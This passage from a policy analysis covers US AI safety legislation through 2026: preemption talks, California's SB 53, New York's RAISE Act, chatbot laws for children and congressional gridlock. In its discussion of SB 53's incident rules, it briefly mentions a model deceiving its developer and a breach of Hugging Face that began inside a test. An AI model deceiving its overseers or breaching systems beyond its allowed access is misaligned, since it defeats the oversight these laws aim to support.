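Toner had recommended licensed auditors to the Senate in September 2024. The idea was common among policy researchers, so the similarity is weak evidence that her testimony influenced the law, but it does show how far the debate had moved from licensing the models themselves.

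In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won the House, Trahan announced on 19 November that she would change this to a floor, so that any state law stricter than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Companies would gain much less from a bill with a floor. It would also be hard to decide which law is stricter when, for instance, one requires incident reports sooner and the other requires more detail.

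### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the same day senators in Washington introduced the AI LEAD Act and the testing bill. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois addressed the same subject in SB 315. The California and New York laws are largely about disclosure.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
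|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers with models trained on more than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same, after amendments the governor negotiated |
| To publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| To report to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
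| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires developers to disclose several things that senators had asked about without getting answers. In 2023 Kennedy asked which tests a model must pass, and in 2024 Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI what threshold sent a model to its safety board. Large developers in California now have to publish how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, how they review safeguards before release, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. With each new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. A materially false or misleading statement about that risk can bring a fine, even if it wasn't made under oath to a committee. However, developers write their own frameworks, and the law sets no minimum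 level of safety for a model.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A critical safety incident generally requires death, injury, a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows catastrophic risk has increased. It is debatable whether OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face qualified, since it injured nobody and began inside a test. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. Grassley's bill would cover every employee and contractor.

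New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban and brought the text closer to California's.

The federal inquiries appear to have had little direct influence on these laws. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53. Newsom then asked a group of academics for recommendations, and the findings at the start of SB 53 cite that group. Wiener began SB 53 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and build a public computing cluster, and added the disclosure rules after the academics reported in June 2025. Some of the people involved in the federal inquiries also took part in the California debate. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to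 Newsom in August 2024 to defend SB 1047 against OpenAI's objections, which they contrasted with Altman's earlier calls for regulation. Altman's public support for rules in 2023 was useful to them, even though it led to no federal rule. Saunders testified to the Senate a month after the letter. In New York the sponsors argued that they were mostly writing into law what the companies had already promised, which suggests that the voluntary commitments influenced them more than any testimony did.

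In the spring of 2025, months before she testified in Washington, Garcia also spoke in Sacramento for a California bill on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed that October. Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, credit the lawsuits over children's deaths with helping to start the wave of state chatbot bills. They cite a count of 464 bills on chatbots and AI in health care across 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025, and more than half of those states had enacted at least one. On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed New York's law, one of the strictest. It will require chatbot operators to verify ages and bar a chatbot from leading minors to believe that it is alive or has a personal relationship with them, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*.

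### Why Congress passed so little

Committee jurisdiction decided where some bills stopped. Hawley and Blumenthal held their hearings in Judiciary, but two of their bills went to Commerce, and Grassley's went to Cassidy's committee. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* records that the House sent its version of that bill to two committees. Lieu has proposed a select committee on AI to get around these divisions, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdiction. Yet the GUARD Act cleared the right committee with no votes against and still waited for a floor vote. Party leaders can bring a bill to the floor whenever they think it is worth the time.

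All five bills had sponsors from both parties, so partisan disagreement is a weak explanation. The sharper disputes were among Republicans. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The parties do divide over preemption, which has held up the broader bills. Republicans who might accept federal rules want them to replace state rules, and most Democrats will not give up state rules for a weaker federal law.

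In Senate talks that September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed making developers prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could test models, and the government might go to court to block the release of a dangerous one. Part of the proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing laws on some of the same risks, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Cruz had convened the hearing at which Altman said prior approval would be disastrous, so his participation was a considerable shift. But Trump had just dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax and said that existing powers were adequate. Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators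 could introduce a bill before the election.

Companies opposed AI legislation but didn't always win. Hawley told Fox News that the GUARD Act had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". In 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The industry also lost the 99–1 vote. Its influence is probably greatest when a bill needs time from an overworked chair or leader, because a company then only has to encourage delay. By September 2026 some of the companies were asking for federal rules, but Hawley distrusted their motives. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations,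 Liability Rules* reported that he accused executives of wanting an exemption from antitrust law and a part in writing the regulations.

Opponents of regulation most often cite competition with China. Cruz built the May 2025 hearing around it, and when Trump rejected new rules, he cited Xi Jinping's refusal to hold AI back. The argument has some force against licensing, which could delay a release by months. It is much weaker against a whistleblower law. Such a law would protect an engineer who reports that China could steal a model, and nobody seems to have explained how that would help China.

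The most important cause is probably the president's opposition to new rules since January 2025, which gives congressional leaders little reason to spend days of floor time on a bill he won't sign. Congress passed the one AI bill he wanted within four months of his return. His opposition doesn't explain 2023 and 2024, when Biden would very likely have signed a bill and Democrats ran the Senate. But Republicans held the House, Schumer spent the autumn of 2023 on his closed forums, and the licensing outline did not become a bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, four short of the 60 they need to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

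### The case for waiting

When Paul blocked the kill switch requirement, he argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions. Instead, he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the most serious risks. Speaker Johnson also said legislation couldn't be rushed.

There is good evidence for some of this. The 2023 outline used GPT-4 as its example of a model whose developer should need a license. By 2025 dozens of models matched it, many of them free to download, and a licensing office would have spent its time on systems that no longer caused much concern. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a much lighter one based on giving people notice. Federal mistakes are harder to fix than state ones because a new bill has to get past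 the same obstacles in Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, similarly argues for leaving the work to states, which can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He opposes a three-year federal override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association that fought Connecticut's law, answered him on the same panel that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so, and that a small company may leave a state whose rules it can't afford to follow. His group's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that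 this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

Kennedy rejected Paul's committee because another study would mean more delay. He had a point, since the Senate had by then held hearings for more than three years and Schumer had run nine forums. Waiting makes sense if Congress learns something in the meantime, which requires information to reach it. The 2023 reporting duty supplied some, and the whistleblower bill would have supplied more. Neither measure restricted what companies could build. Of the proposals Congress put off, these were the easiest to try and to undo, as Trump showed when he ended the reporting duty with a signature.
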